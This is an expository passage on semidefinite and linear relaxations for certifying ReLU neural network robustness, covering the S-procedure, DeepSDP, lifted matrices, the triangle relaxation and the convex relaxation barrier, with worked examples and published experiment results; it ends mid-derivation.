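The following identity holds for all real $x$ and $y$:

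$$0.875-(y-0.75x)\ =\ \tfrac18(x+1)(3-x)+\tfrac12\,y(x-y)+\tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac x2-y+1\bigr)^2.$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the equation, since the $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$ terms cancel. The first term on the right is nonnegative on the interval, the second is zero on the graph of the ReLU, and the third is a square, so $y-0.75x\le 0.875$ for every allowed input. This bound is 0.125 above the true maximum.

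In matrix form, with $w=(x,y,1)$, the same certificate reads

$$\underbrace{\tfrac18\begin{bmatrix}-2&0&2\\0&0&0\\2&0&6\end{bmatrix}}_{M_{\rm in}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&-2&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}}_{M_{\rm mid}}+\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&0&-\tfrac34\\0&0&1\\-\tfrac34&1&-\tfrac74\end{bmatrix}}_{M_{\rm out}}=-\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12\\-1\\1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12&-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

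The right-hand side is negative semidefinite because it turns $w$ into $-(\tfrac x2-y+1)^2$. (Each matrix represents twice the corresponding scalar expression, which is why the factor ½ in front of the square has gone.)

To find the multipliers, write $\gamma$ for the weight on the interval constraint and $\lambda$ for the weight on $y(x-y)$, and leave out the two linear constraints for now. Subtracting the weighted constraints from $d-(y-0.75x)$ and completing the square in $y$ leaves the remainder

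$$\lambda\Bigl(y-\tfrac x2-\tfrac1{2\lambda}\Bigr)^2+\bigl(\gamma-\tfrac\lambda4\bigr)x^2+\bigl(\tfrac14-2\gamma\bigr)x+d-3\gamma-\tfrac1{4\lambda}.$$

This must be nonnegative for all $x$ and $y$. For any $x$ there is a $y$ that makes the square zero, so the sum of the other terms must be nonnegative for every $x$, which requires $\lambda\le 4\gamma$. Setting $\gamma=\tfrac18$ removes the term linear in $x$. Then $\lambda$ can be at most $\tfrac12$, and $d$ must be at least $\tfrac38+\tfrac1{4\lambda}$. The smallest bound is at $\lambda=\tfrac12$, where $d=\tfrac38+\tfrac12=0.875$.

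Perhaps a different $\gamma$, or some weight on $y\ge 0$ and $y\ge x$, would do better. Two test points rule this out. Neither is on the graph, and both lie on the line $y=\tfrac x2+1$, where the square in the certificate is zero. Give the point $(-1,\tfrac12)$ the weight 5/8 and the point $(3,\tfrac52)$ the weight 3/8:

| Expression | At (−1, ½) | At (3, 5/2) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
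| $(x+1)(3-x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $y(x-y)$ | −3/4 | 5/4 | 0 |
| $y$ | 1/2 | 5/2 | 5/4 |
| $y-x$ | 3/2 | −1/2 | 3/4 |
| $y-0.75x$ | 5/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 |

Any certificate for a bound $d$ is an identity that holds at every point of the plane, so its two sides have the same weighted average. One side averages to $d-\tfrac78$. The other side's average is nonnegative because the interval and ReLU terms average to zero whatever their multipliers, the two linear terms have positive averages and nonnegative multipliers, and the remainder is never negative. So $d\ge\tfrac78$, and 0.875 is the best bound these constraints can give.

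### When the S-procedure loses nothing

The 0.125 gap comes from adding the constraints together. Taken separately, the two constraints in the certificate confine $(x,y)$ to the part of the double wedge between $x=-1$ and $x=3$, where the maximum of $y-0.75x$ is still 0.75.

De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty explain this kind of loss geometrically. Each point $z$ produces a list of values $(q_0(z),q_1(z),\dots,q_k(z))$. The desired inequality fails if some point's list has a negative first entry and no other negative entries. Multipliers cannot exist if any weighted average of several lists has this pattern. If no average has it, multipliers exist, provided that some point satisfies all the known inequalities strictly. The S-procedure therefore works only when the pattern is absent from averages of lists as well as from single lists. In the one-neuron example, the two test points produce an average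 with this pattern for every $d$ below 0.875, although no single point of the region violates the bound until $d$ falls below 0.75.

This difference disappears, making the S-procedure lossless, when there is only one constraint $q_1(z)\ge 0$ and some point satisfies it strictly. Yakubovich proved this result, called the S-lemma, in 1971. *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) gives three proofs. The original one uses a theorem by Dines that the pairs $(q_0(z),q_1(z))$ form a convex set when both functions are purely quadratic, so every average of two pairs is also the pair of some point. A line separates this set from the forbidden pairs, and the line's slope gives the multiplier. If the functions also have linear or constant terms, adding a variable makes every term quadratic.

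The regularity condition, that some point satisfies the constraint strictly, is necessary. Let $q_1(z)=-z^2$ and $q_0(z)=z$ for a single number $z$. Only $z=0$ satisfies $q_1(z)\ge 0$, and $q_0(0)=0$, so $q_1(z)\ge 0$ implies $q_0(z)\ge 0$. But for every $\tau$, $z+\tau z^2$ is negative for negative $z$ close to zero. *S-Lemma with Equality and Its Applications* (Xia, 2014) cites a general result that the equivalence fails for some $q_0$ whenever this condition is missing.

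If the input set is a Euclidean ball and every neuron is stable, the network is linear on the ball. The ball is then the only quadratic constraint, so by the S-lemma the bound on a linear function of the output is exact. An unstable neuron adds a second quadratic constraint, and *Conic S-Procedure And Constrained Dissipativity* notes that the S-procedure for real quadratic forms is in general lossy with two or more constraints.

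Pólik and Terlaky illustrate the loss with the inequalities $u^2\ge 1$, $v^2\ge 1$, $u\ge 0$ and $v\ge 0$. Together they imply $uv\ge 1$, but no weighted sum of them proves it. By the averaging argument, it is enough to consider the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) with equal weights. There $u^2-1$, $v^2-1$, $u$ and $v$ all average to 1, while $uv-1$ averages to −1. Each point violates one of the four inequalities, but this can't be seen from the averages.

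Some problems with several constraints are still lossless. The Farkas lemma, a standard result on systems of linear inequalities, shows this for linear functions. Pólik and Terlaky add the case in which all the functions, including $q_0$, are weighted sums of squares. *Conditional Infimum, Hidden Convexity and S-Procedure* (2026) allows a more general $q_0$ under extra conditions but still requires the constraints to be sums of squares, which excludes the ReLU constraint because it contains the product $xy$. Derinkuyu and Pınar also report a theorem by Polyak for two constraints on three or more variables. It requires some weighted sum of the two constraint matrices to be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. The one-neuron example fails this test because only the interval constraint contributes to the diagonal entries for $x^2$ and the constant. It contributes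 −2 to the first and 6 to the second, so no weight makes both positive.

According to *Semidefinite Relaxation and New Conditions for Sign-Definiteness of the Quadratic Form* (2018), the S-procedure is exact for a relaxed version of the problem, even when it is only a sufficient test for the original. For DeepSDP, the relaxed version is the lifted problem described in the next section. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) show in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* that DeepSDP is the dual of this lifted problem.

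### Stacking the layers

Deeper networks need no new idea. Fazlyab and colleagues collect the input and all post-activations in one long vector $\mathbf y=(v,y^1,\dots,y^L)$. All the pre-activations together are then $\mathbf A\mathbf y+\mathbf b$, and all the post-activations are $\mathbf B\mathbf y$, with

$$\mathbf A=\begin{bmatrix}W^1&0&\cdots&0&0\\0&W^2&\cdots&0&0\\\vdots&&\ddots&&\vdots\\0&0&\cdots&W^L&0\end{bmatrix},\quad
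\mathbf b=\begin{bmatrix}b^1\\b^2\\\vdots\\b^L\end{bmatrix},\quad
\mathbf B=\begin{bmatrix}0&I&0&\cdots&0\\0&0&I&\cdots&0\\\vdots&&&\ddots&\vdots\\0&0&0&\cdots&I\end{bmatrix}.$$

The middle matrix is again $M_{\rm mid}=E_{\rm mid}^\top Q E_{\rm mid}$. But $E_{\rm mid}$ now has the block rows $(\mathbf A,\ \mathbf b)$, $(\mathbf B,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$, so it maps $(\mathbf y,1)$ to all pre-activations, all post-activations and the constant 1.

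The matrix $M_{\rm in}$ still involves only $v$, and $M_{\rm out}$ involves only $v$ and the last layer $y^L$. The three matrices must again sum to a negative semidefinite matrix, and the proof is unchanged. Because $Q$ now acts on all neurons at once, it can include constraints that couple different layers.

With $n_0$ inputs and $n$ hidden neurons in total, the matrix inequality has $n_0+n+1$ rows. A box on the inputs contributes $n_0$ multipliers, and the three constraints on each ReLU contribute $3n$. Coupling every pair of neurons adds another $n(n-1)/2$. For a network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the inequality has 403 rows, with 1,200 multipliers for the individual neurons and 79,800 for the pairs.

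Fazlyab and colleagues found that the multipliers coupling neurons in the same layer could be left out because they did not visibly tighten the bounds, whereas those coupling neurons across layers were very effective. Most pairs were redundant, but the researchers could not tell in advance which ones. For box inputs, they also tried products of bounds on different coordinates, such as $(v_i-\underline v_i)(\overline v_j-v_j)\ge 0$, and saw no improvement.

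### Experiments with DeepSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues tested the method mainly on small networks with random weights, on a personal computer with 8 GB of memory. They used interval arithmetic to compute the pre-activation bounds.

Their main comparison used 100 random networks at each depth from one to five hidden layers, all with ten inputs and one output. Each input could vary by 0.2 around 1, and the task was to bound the largest output. They compared their method with an exact mixed-integer program, an earlier semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, and a linear programming relaxation by Wong and Kolter. The table gives average upper bounds, where smaller is better, with average running times in brackets. The linear program's running time was negligible.

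| Hidden layers | Mixed-integer (exact) | DeepSDP | Earlier semidefinite relaxation | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 (0.04 s) | 1.12 (0.8 s) | 1.13 (0.6 s) | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 (26 s) | 2.52 (8 s) | 2.74 (5 s) | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 (34 s) | 12.21 (31 s) | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 (79 s) | 54.15 (95 s) | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 (165 s) | 266.3 (208 s) | 3,004.9 |

DeepSDP's average bound is about 5% above the exact value with one hidden layer and about 24% above it with two. Its advantage over the earlier semidefinite relaxation grows with depth and reaches 18% at five layers. The linear program's bounds are much looser than either. There are no exact values from three layers on, so it is unclear how much of the growth in the bounds comes from larger network outputs and how much from looseness. Fazlyab and colleagues also do not state how many neurons the layers had, which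 makes the running times hard to interpret.

In a second test, they plotted the set of possible outputs for networks with two inputs, two outputs and up to four hidden layers of 100 neurons. They enclosed this set in a polygon, solving one semidefinite program for each side. DeepSDP's polygons were again tighter than those of the earlier semidefinite relaxation, most visibly for the deeper networks. However, Azuma and colleagues cite a comparison in which DeepSDP was less accurate than other methods, which they attribute to the relaxation not always being tight.

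One experiment used a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, trained to imitate a controller that steers a system with two state variables. Two additional ReLU layers kept the network's output within the permitted range. The system's next state is a linear function of its current state and the network's output, so the matrix $S$ can express a bound on the next state. Using DeepSDP, Fazlyab and colleagues proved that any state with both variables between −0.65 and 0.65 leads to another state in the same square, so the system never leaves the square once inside. This was the largest such square they could find, although the system's limits allow values up to 5.

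## Why do exact constraints give only an over-approximation?

Only points on the ReLU graph satisfy the three constraints. Yet for the neuron on $[-1,3]$, the best certificate they could give was 0.875, while the true maximum was 0.75. The gap is easier to understand if the verifier searches for the worst point in an enlarged set of candidates instead of searching for multipliers. This search is the semidefinite relaxation in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018).

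### Replacing products with matrix entries

Take one neuron with pre-activation $x$ in $[l,u]$ and post-activation $y$, and let $w=(x,y,1)$. The matrix $ww^\top$ lists all products of the entries of $w$. The relaxation replaces the products $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$ with new unknowns:

$$ww^\top=\begin{bmatrix}x^2&xy&x\\xy&y^2&y\\x&y&1\end{bmatrix}\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad G=\begin{bmatrix}G_{xx}&G_{xy}&x\\G_{xy}&G_{yy}&y\\x&y&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

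$G$ is the lifted matrix. The ReLU condition $y^2=xy$ and the interval condition $(x-l)(u-x)\ge 0$ are quadratic in $x$ and $y$ but linear in the entries of $G$, so the neuron's full description becomes

$$y\ge 0,\quad y\ge x,\quad G_{yy}=G_{xy},\quad G_{xx}\le (l+u)x-lu,\quad G\succeq 0,\quad \operatorname{rank} G=1.$$

Here $G\succeq 0$ means $G$ is positive semidefinite, and rank one means every row is a multiple of a single row. Since the bottom right entry is 1, rank one forces $G_{xx}=x^2$, $G_{xy}=xy$ and $G_{yy}=y^2$. So far this is the original problem in new notation, and it is just as hard to solve.

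All the conditions are convex except the last, the rank condition. Zhang writes that the reformulation collects the ReLU's nonconvexity there. Deleting the rank condition leaves a semidefinite program, and this deletion causes all the loss of precision.

A small example shows what the program then admits. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) are both on the graph, and the average of their two matrices is

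$$\tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&0&0\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&\tfrac12&0\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\0&\tfrac12&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank two and meets all the other conditions for $l=-1$ and $u=1$. Its last column gives the midpoint $x=0$, $y=\tfrac12$. The quadratic inequality excluded this point when applied to actual numbers.

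Every positive semidefinite $G$ with a 1 in the corner is an average of this kind. Its other entries are the average values of $x^2$, $xy$, $y^2$, $x$ and $y$ for some random point $(x, y)$ in the plane. The relaxation therefore requires the ReLU constraints to hold only on average, so the random point need not lie on the graph.

The two test points from the previous section, $(-1,\tfrac12)$ with weight 5/8 and $(3,\tfrac52)$ with weight 3/8, make use of this freedom, because their violations of $y(x-y)=0$ cancel. Their average matrix is

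$$G=\begin{bmatrix}4&\tfrac52&\tfrac12\\\tfrac52&\tfrac52&\tfrac54\\\tfrac12&\tfrac54&1\end{bmatrix},$$

which satisfies every condition on $[-1,3]$ except the rank condition. At its $x=\tfrac12$ and $y=\tfrac54$, the objective $y-0.75x$ equals 0.875, the same value as the certificate.

The agreement is no accident, since the certificate and the lifted problem are duals. Each multiplier belongs to one linear condition on $G$, and the remainder in the S-procedure belongs to $G\succeq 0$. Replacing the products in the earlier certificate with entries of $G$ gives

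$$0.875-(y-0.75x)=\tfrac18(2x+3-G_{xx})+\tfrac12(G_{xy}-G_{yy})+\tfrac12\,a^\top G\,a,\qquad a=(\tfrac12,-1,1).$$

Each term on the right is again nonnegative, the last one now because $G$ is positive semidefinite, so no admitted matrix can give a value above 0.875. In general, every certificate gives an upper bound on every lifted value. According to a result cited by Azuma and colleagues, the best of these bounds equals the largest lifted value if both problems have optimal solutions and the set of optimal multipliers is bounded.

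For a whole hidden layer, $w$ is again $(v,y,1)$, and each neuron's condition is still linear in the entries of $G$. With 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, $G$ has 1,285 rows and 826,255 distinct entries.

### The vector picture

Raghunathan and colleagues also interpret the relaxation geometrically. Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between some vectors, so $G$ can be described by a unit vector $\vec e$ and two further vectors $\vec x$ and $\vec y$. The numbers $x$ and $y$ are the components of these vectors along $\vec e$, and $G_{xx}$, $G_{xy}$ and $G_{yy}$ are $\|\vec x\|^2$, $\vec x\cdot\vec y$ and $\|\vec y\|^2$. The matrix has rank one exactly when $\vec x$ and $\vec y$ both lie on the line through $\vec e$, so when the rank condition is dropped, they no longer have to lie on that line.

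The condition $G_{yy}=G_{xy}$ is now $\vec y\cdot(\vec y-\vec x)=0$, so $\vec y$ is perpendicular to $\vec y-\vec x$. By the theorem that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle, $\vec y$ lies on the sphere whose diameter is the segment from the origin to $\vec x$, with centre $\vec x/2$ and radius $\|\vec x\|/2$. If $\vec x$ is on the line through $\vec e$, the sphere meets that line only at 0 and $\vec x$, the two values a ReLU can take, but many points off the line also satisfy the condition.

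Zhang uses the inequality $y(y-x)\le 0$, which turns the sphere into a solid ball. The conditions $y\ge 0$ and $y\ge x$ then cut the ball with a plane perpendicular to $\vec e$ and keep the part on the far side, which is a spherical cap. The equality and inequality versions admit the same values of $y$.

The largest value is now easy to find. The highest point of the sphere in the direction of $\vec e$ is its centre's height plus its radius, so

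$$y\ \le\ \frac{x+\|\vec x\|}{2}.$$

Only the interval condition limits $\|\vec x\|$, through $\|\vec x\|^2\le (l+u)x-lu$. At a fixed $x$ in $[l,u]$, the largest admitted output is therefore

$$y_{\max}(x)\ =\ \frac{x+\sqrt{(l+u)x-lu}}{2}.$$

The relaxation is loose to the extent that $\vec x$ can point away from $\vec e$. The squared distance from $\vec x$ to the line along $\vec e$ is $\|\vec x\|^2-x^2$, which is at most $(x-l)(u-x)$. This bound is zero at $x=l$ and $x=u$, so the relaxation is exact there. For $[-1,3]$ and $x=1$, the squared distance can be as large as 4, so $\vec x$ can have length $\sqrt5$. The relaxation then admits outputs up to $(1+\sqrt5)/2\approx1.618$, while the ReLU gives 1.

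### Comparison with the triangle relaxation

The standard linear alternative is the triangle relaxation, the smallest convex set that contains the graph over $[l,u]$. For an unstable neuron it has three sides:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le \frac{u}{u-l}(x-l).$$

The third side joins the graph's two end points, $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$. The lifted set shares the two lower sides but has a curved upper edge. On $[-1,3]$ the two upper edges compare as follows:

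| $x$ | ReLU | Triangle's upper edge | Lifted set's upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.866 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.618 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The curved edge passes through the same end points as the straight one and bulges above it, because the square root is concave. The largest vertical difference is

$$\frac{(u+l)^2}{8(u-l)},$$

which is 0.125 here, at $x=\tfrac12$. It vanishes only when $l=-u$. In that case the square root is constant and both edges are the line $y=(x+u)/2$.

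The difference of 0.125 is also the gap of the earlier certificate. The objective $y-0.75x$ measures height above a line parallel to the triangle's upper edge, so it is largest where the curve bulges furthest above that edge. Adding the edge as a further constraint closes the gap, because $y\le 0.75(x+1)$ rearranges to $y-0.75x\le 0.75$, and 0.75 is the true maximum.

The formula for $y_{\max}$ can also be loose for stable neurons. A neuron with pre-activation between 1 and 3 always outputs $y=x$, but the formula gives $(2+\sqrt5)/2\approx2.118$ at $x=2$. A verifier avoids this error by imposing $y=x$ directly.

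### The limit on treating neurons singly

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron when only its pre-activation is considered. Its weakness in a network is that it constrains each neuron separately. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how much this loosens the bounds.

Salman and colleagues considered relaxations that bound each activation from above and below as a function of its pre-activation. For ReLU networks, the best relaxation of this kind is the linear program that uses the triangle at every neuron. Some verifiers seem to avoid relaxing the activation, because they attach multipliers to the original equations between layers and solve the resulting dual problem. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound these verifiers can give equals that of the triangle program.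 Their result doesn't cover quadratic constraints, which also involve products of variables.

They then measured how loose this best linear program is. A fair test needs the tightest pre-activation bounds the method can provide, and computing them takes two linear programs per hidden neuron. They ran these on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total. The results below bound the robust error of networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unmodified or under some allowed perturbation. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the network's gradient to search for a harmful perturbation.

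| Training | $\epsilon$ | Found by attack | Mixed-integer range | Best triangle program | Faster approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the linear bound itself | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the first two networks, even the best triangle program leaves roughly twice as many images uncertified as the mixed-integer solver, which had an hour per problem. The third network differs because its training had already made the linear bound accurate. Salman and colleagues called the limit a convex relaxation barrier and gave three likely causes: the intervals do not capture correlations within a layer, their errors accumulate from layer to layer, and each unstable neuron adds some looseness.

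The maximum network is a small example of the barrier. On the unit box, its only unstable neuron has pre-activation $v_1-v_2$ in $[-1,1]$, so the triangle relaxation gives $y\le(v_1-v_2+1)/2$. The output $y+v_2$ is then bounded above by $(v_1+v_2+1)/2$, which equals 1.5 at $(1,1)$, while the true maximum is 1. Changing the weights would not help, since *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof by Baader and colleagues that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs.

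The barrier holds only when each neuron is relaxed as a function of the single number $x$. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) instead derives the smallest convex set for one neuron as a function of all its inputs. For the unstable neuron above, this gives two upper bounds, $y\le v_1$ and $y\le 1-v_2$. The second rearranges to $y+v_2\le 1$, so the bound is exact. The set can need exponentially many inequalities, but the paper's algorithm finds a violated one in linear time, so a solver can add them only as needed. With $n$ inputs, the triangle's upper bound can exceed the one from this set by an amount proportional to $n$. In the paper's experiments, a fast method built on these inequalities certified more images than the best triangle program.

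### What the shared matrix adds

The semidefinite relaxation gets past the barrier by another route: all neurons share one matrix, and therefore one set of vectors. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons,

$$y_1=\max(0,\,v_1+v_2),\qquad y_2=\max(0,\,v_1-v_2),$$

and the task of maximising $y_1+y_2$. Let both inputs range over $[-1,1]$. The true maximum is 2: if both neurons are active the sum is $2v_1$, and if only one is active it is at most $|v_1|+|v_2|$.

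Both pre-activations lie in $[-2,2]$, so the triangles give $y_1\le(v_1+v_2+2)/2$ and $y_2\le(v_1-v_2+2)/2$. Adding these gives $v_1+2$, and the linear bound is 3.

In the semidefinite relaxation, the inputs become vectors $\vec v_1$ and $\vec v_2$ of length at most 1, and the pre-activations become their sum and difference. By the parallelogram law,

$$\|\vec v_1+\vec v_2\|^2+\|\vec v_1-\vec v_2\|^2\ =\ 2\|\vec v_1\|^2+2\|\vec v_2\|^2\ \le\ 4.$$

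If one pre-activation vector is long, the other must be short. Their lengths add up to at most $2\sqrt2$, so

$$y_1+y_2\ \le\ \frac{2v_1+\|\vec v_1+\vec v_2\|+\|\vec v_1-\vec v_2\|}{2}\ \le\ 1+\sqrt2\ \approx\ 2.414.$$

The bound is attained when $\vec v_1=\vec e$ and $\vec v_2$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $\vec e$. The semidefinite relaxation is still loose, but it removes more than half of the linear program's gap.

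The semidefinite relaxation couples the neurons even when the inputs are fixed. At $v_1=v_2=\tfrac12$, the triangles in the linear program allow any point in a rectangle with $y_1$ between 1 and 1.5 and $y_2$ between 0 and 1, so each neuron can reach its own limit regardless of the other. The semidefinite relaxation also requires $(y_1-\tfrac12)^2+y_2^2\le1$, which excludes the corner (1.5, 1).

A similar calculation works for the maximum network if the verifier first replaces the network's two stable neurons with the identity and zero. The interval condition for an input in $[0,1]$ places its vector in the ball with centre $\vec e/2$ and radius ½, and the parallelogram law then bounds the output by $(1+\sqrt2)/2\approx1.207$. This bound lies between the triangle's 1.5 and the exact 1, and it is enough to certify the threshold 1.5, on which interval arithmetic gave a false alarm.

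So neither relaxation contains the other in general. The triangle is smaller for one neuron on an asymmetric interval, and the semidefinite set is smaller in the two examples above. Having more than one neuron does not by itself make the semidefinite bound tighter. With two copies of the $[-1,3]$ neuron on independent inputs, the semidefinite bound on the summed objectives is 1.75 and the triangle's is the exact 1.5, because there is no dependence between the neurons for the semidefinite relaxation to exploit. A verifier that uses both sets of constraints gives bounds at least as tight as either set alone.

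### How large the gain can be

The advantage of coupling can grow with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues proved this for one hidden layer with $d$ inputs in $[-1,1]$ and $m$ neurons, with each weight randomly set to +1 or −1 and the output equal to the sum of the post-activations. The linear bound is at least $md/2$. The semidefinite bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $m+d$.

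The linear half of the proof follows because each pre-activation lies in $[-d,d]$, so at the zero input the triangles allow $y_i=d/2$ for all $m$ neurons.

For the other half, let $\|W\|$ be the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen a vector. Summing the ReLU condition over the neurons gives

$$\sum_i\|\vec y_i\|^2=\sum_i\vec y_i\cdot\vec x_i\ \le\ \|W\|\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\|\vec v_j\|^2}\ \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\|\vec y_i\|^2}\ \le\ \|W\|\sqrt d\ \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\|\vec y_i\|^2}.$$

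Hence $\sqrt{\sum_i\|\vec y_i\|^2}$ is at most $\|W\|\sqrt d$, and the output is at most $\sqrt m$ times that, or $\|W\|\sqrt{md}$. The random signs largely cancel, so $\|W\|$ is near $\sqrt m+\sqrt d$, which gives the stated bound.

With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, $\|W\|$ is typically about 20, so the semidefinite bound is at most about 2,000, compared with at least 5,000 for the linear program. When $m=d$, the ratio of the linear program's bound to the semidefinite bound grows at least as fast as $\sqrt d$. The true maximum also grows at least as fast as $d^{1.5}$, since even a random corner of the box gives an output of about $0.4\,m\sqrt d$, so the semidefinite bound is off by at most a constant factor here. This setting favors the semidefinite bound because the intervals are all symmetric, which makes the lifted set no looser than the triangle on any single neuron. The weights here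 are also random, unlike those of a trained network.

Coupling matters most when the input set links the coordinates, as a Euclidean ball does. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, point out that the smallest box around a ball in $n$ dimensions has corners $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Methods that bound each neuron over this box give looser bounds because of the extra distance. Suppose that 100 neurons each apply the ReLU to one coordinate of a vector of length at most 1. The sum of their outputs is at most 10. The semidefinite bound is also 10, because the vectors that represent the outputs in the relaxation have squared lengths that add up to at most 1. Triangles built on the box give 55, even if the final step restricts the input to the ball.

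Chiu and colleagues derived a linear bound from the semidefinite relaxation and included it in a fast verifier, which added one parameter per layer. They proved that the bound can be up to $\sqrt n$ times tighter than bounds for individual neurons. They tested the method on an image classifier with about 65,000 neurons, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean ball. It certified 63.5% of the images, while three leading verifiers that bound each neuron separately certified 2.5%, 5.0% and 6.0%. A crude baseline that multiplies the largest stretching factors of all the layers certified 47.5%. Since this baseline uses almost no information about the ReLUs, much of the three verifiers' failure must come from how they handle the ball.

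Treating neurons jointly can also give loose bounds. Mao and colleagues studied the tightest relaxation that uses linear inequalities to enclose the joint behaviour of all neurons in each layer. In one of their examples, the first hidden layer maps the square $[-1,1]^2$ to a set of outputs $(u_1, u_2)$ that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The later layers compute $|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|$. The true minimum is 1, but any convex set containing the first layer's outputs also contains (1, 1), where the value is 0. They proved that for other networks this error can be arbitrarily large.

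### The 2018 experiments

Raghunathan and colleagues tested their relaxation on three MNIST networks trained without it. The first two had one hidden layer of 500 neurons. One of these was trained with a penalty on a bound on its gradient, and the other with Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation. The third network had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained on images altered by a PGD attack. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The table shows the share of 1,000 test images that each method failed to certify, along with the attack's success rate, which is a lower bound on the true error.

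| | Gradient-trained | Linear-trained | Attack-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error found by PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The older bounds were useful only on the networks trained for them and left more than 90% of images uncertified on the others. The semidefinite relaxation gave useful results on all three networks and was better than each older bound, even on the network trained for that bound. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the linear program's failure on the gradient-trained network to unstable neurons. For a typical image, 75% of that network's hidden neurons were unstable, compared with 20% for the linear-trained network.

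On the attack-trained network, both relaxations used pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic. These bounds are loose in deeper layers, so the linear program's 100% uncertified rate is probably worse than the triangle relaxation could achieve with better bounds. The semidefinite relaxation also depended on the bounds, and without the interval conditions at the intermediate layers it left more than 90% of images uncertified. The vector picture explains this result, because those conditions keep the vectors in the hidden layers short.

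It is unclear how much of the remaining difference between 9% and 18% is due to looseness. After the attack, the correct class led by an average of 1.2 on the uncertified images and 4.5 on the certified ones. Many uncertified images were therefore close to being misclassified, and a stronger attack might have succeeded on some of them.

The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the linear program took about 5. At the time, the semidefinite result was competitive even with exact search. It certified an error of at most 20% on the gradient-trained network, while Tjeng and Tedrake's mixed-integer method had certified at most 30%. If their solver had settled every image, its bound would have been no higher than 20%, so it had presumably left many images undecided.

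## When is the relaxation exact for one hidden layer?

The gaps in the earlier examples depend on the quantity being bounded as much as on the network. For the neuron on $[-1,3]$, the semidefinite bound on $y-0.75x$ was 0.125 too high, but the bound on $y$ alone is 3, which is exact. For a single neuron, we can identify precisely which quantities have exact bounds. Several published theorems address a whole layer, but not all of them hold as stated.

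Zhang calls a relaxation tight only if the lifted problem has a unique solution and that solution has rank one. The reason is practical: interior-point methods, the standard algorithms for semidefinite programs, converge to a solution of the highest possible rank. If the problem has other solutions besides a rank-one solution, the solver converges to one of higher rank and returns no worst-case input.

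Tightness in Zhang's sense is stricter than requiring an exact value, as the neuron on $[-1,1]$ shows. Its largest lifted output at $x$ is $(x+1)/2$, so the lifted value of $y-\tfrac12x$ can reach ½ at every $x$ in the interval. The true maximum is also ½, at both end points, so the value is exact. But the relaxation is not tight in Zhang's sense, because the solver may return any average of the two end points.

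### The nearest input that reaches a target

Zhang studied a question slightly different from the worst margin. Given an input and a target output, how far must the input move before the output comes within $\rho$ of the target? For one neuron with input $\hat x$ and target $\hat y$, this is

$$\min_x\ |x-\hat x|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |\max(0,x)-\hat y|\le\rho.$$

Take $\hat x=-1$, $\hat y=1$ and $\rho=0.75$. The output must be at least 0.25, so the nearest suitable input is 0.25, at distance 1.25. The semidefinite relaxation gives only 1.146.

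The vector picture, in which the output vector lies in the ball with centre $\vec x/2$ and radius $\|\vec x\|/2$, explains this number. If the target $\hat y\,\vec e$ lies above the part of the ball that the ReLU conditions allow, its distance from that part is $\|\hat y\,\vec e-\vec x/2\|-\|\vec x\|/2$. Requiring this to be at most $\rho$, and doubling both sides, gives

$$\|\vec x-2\hat y\,\vec e\|-\|\vec x\|\ \le\ 2\rho.$$

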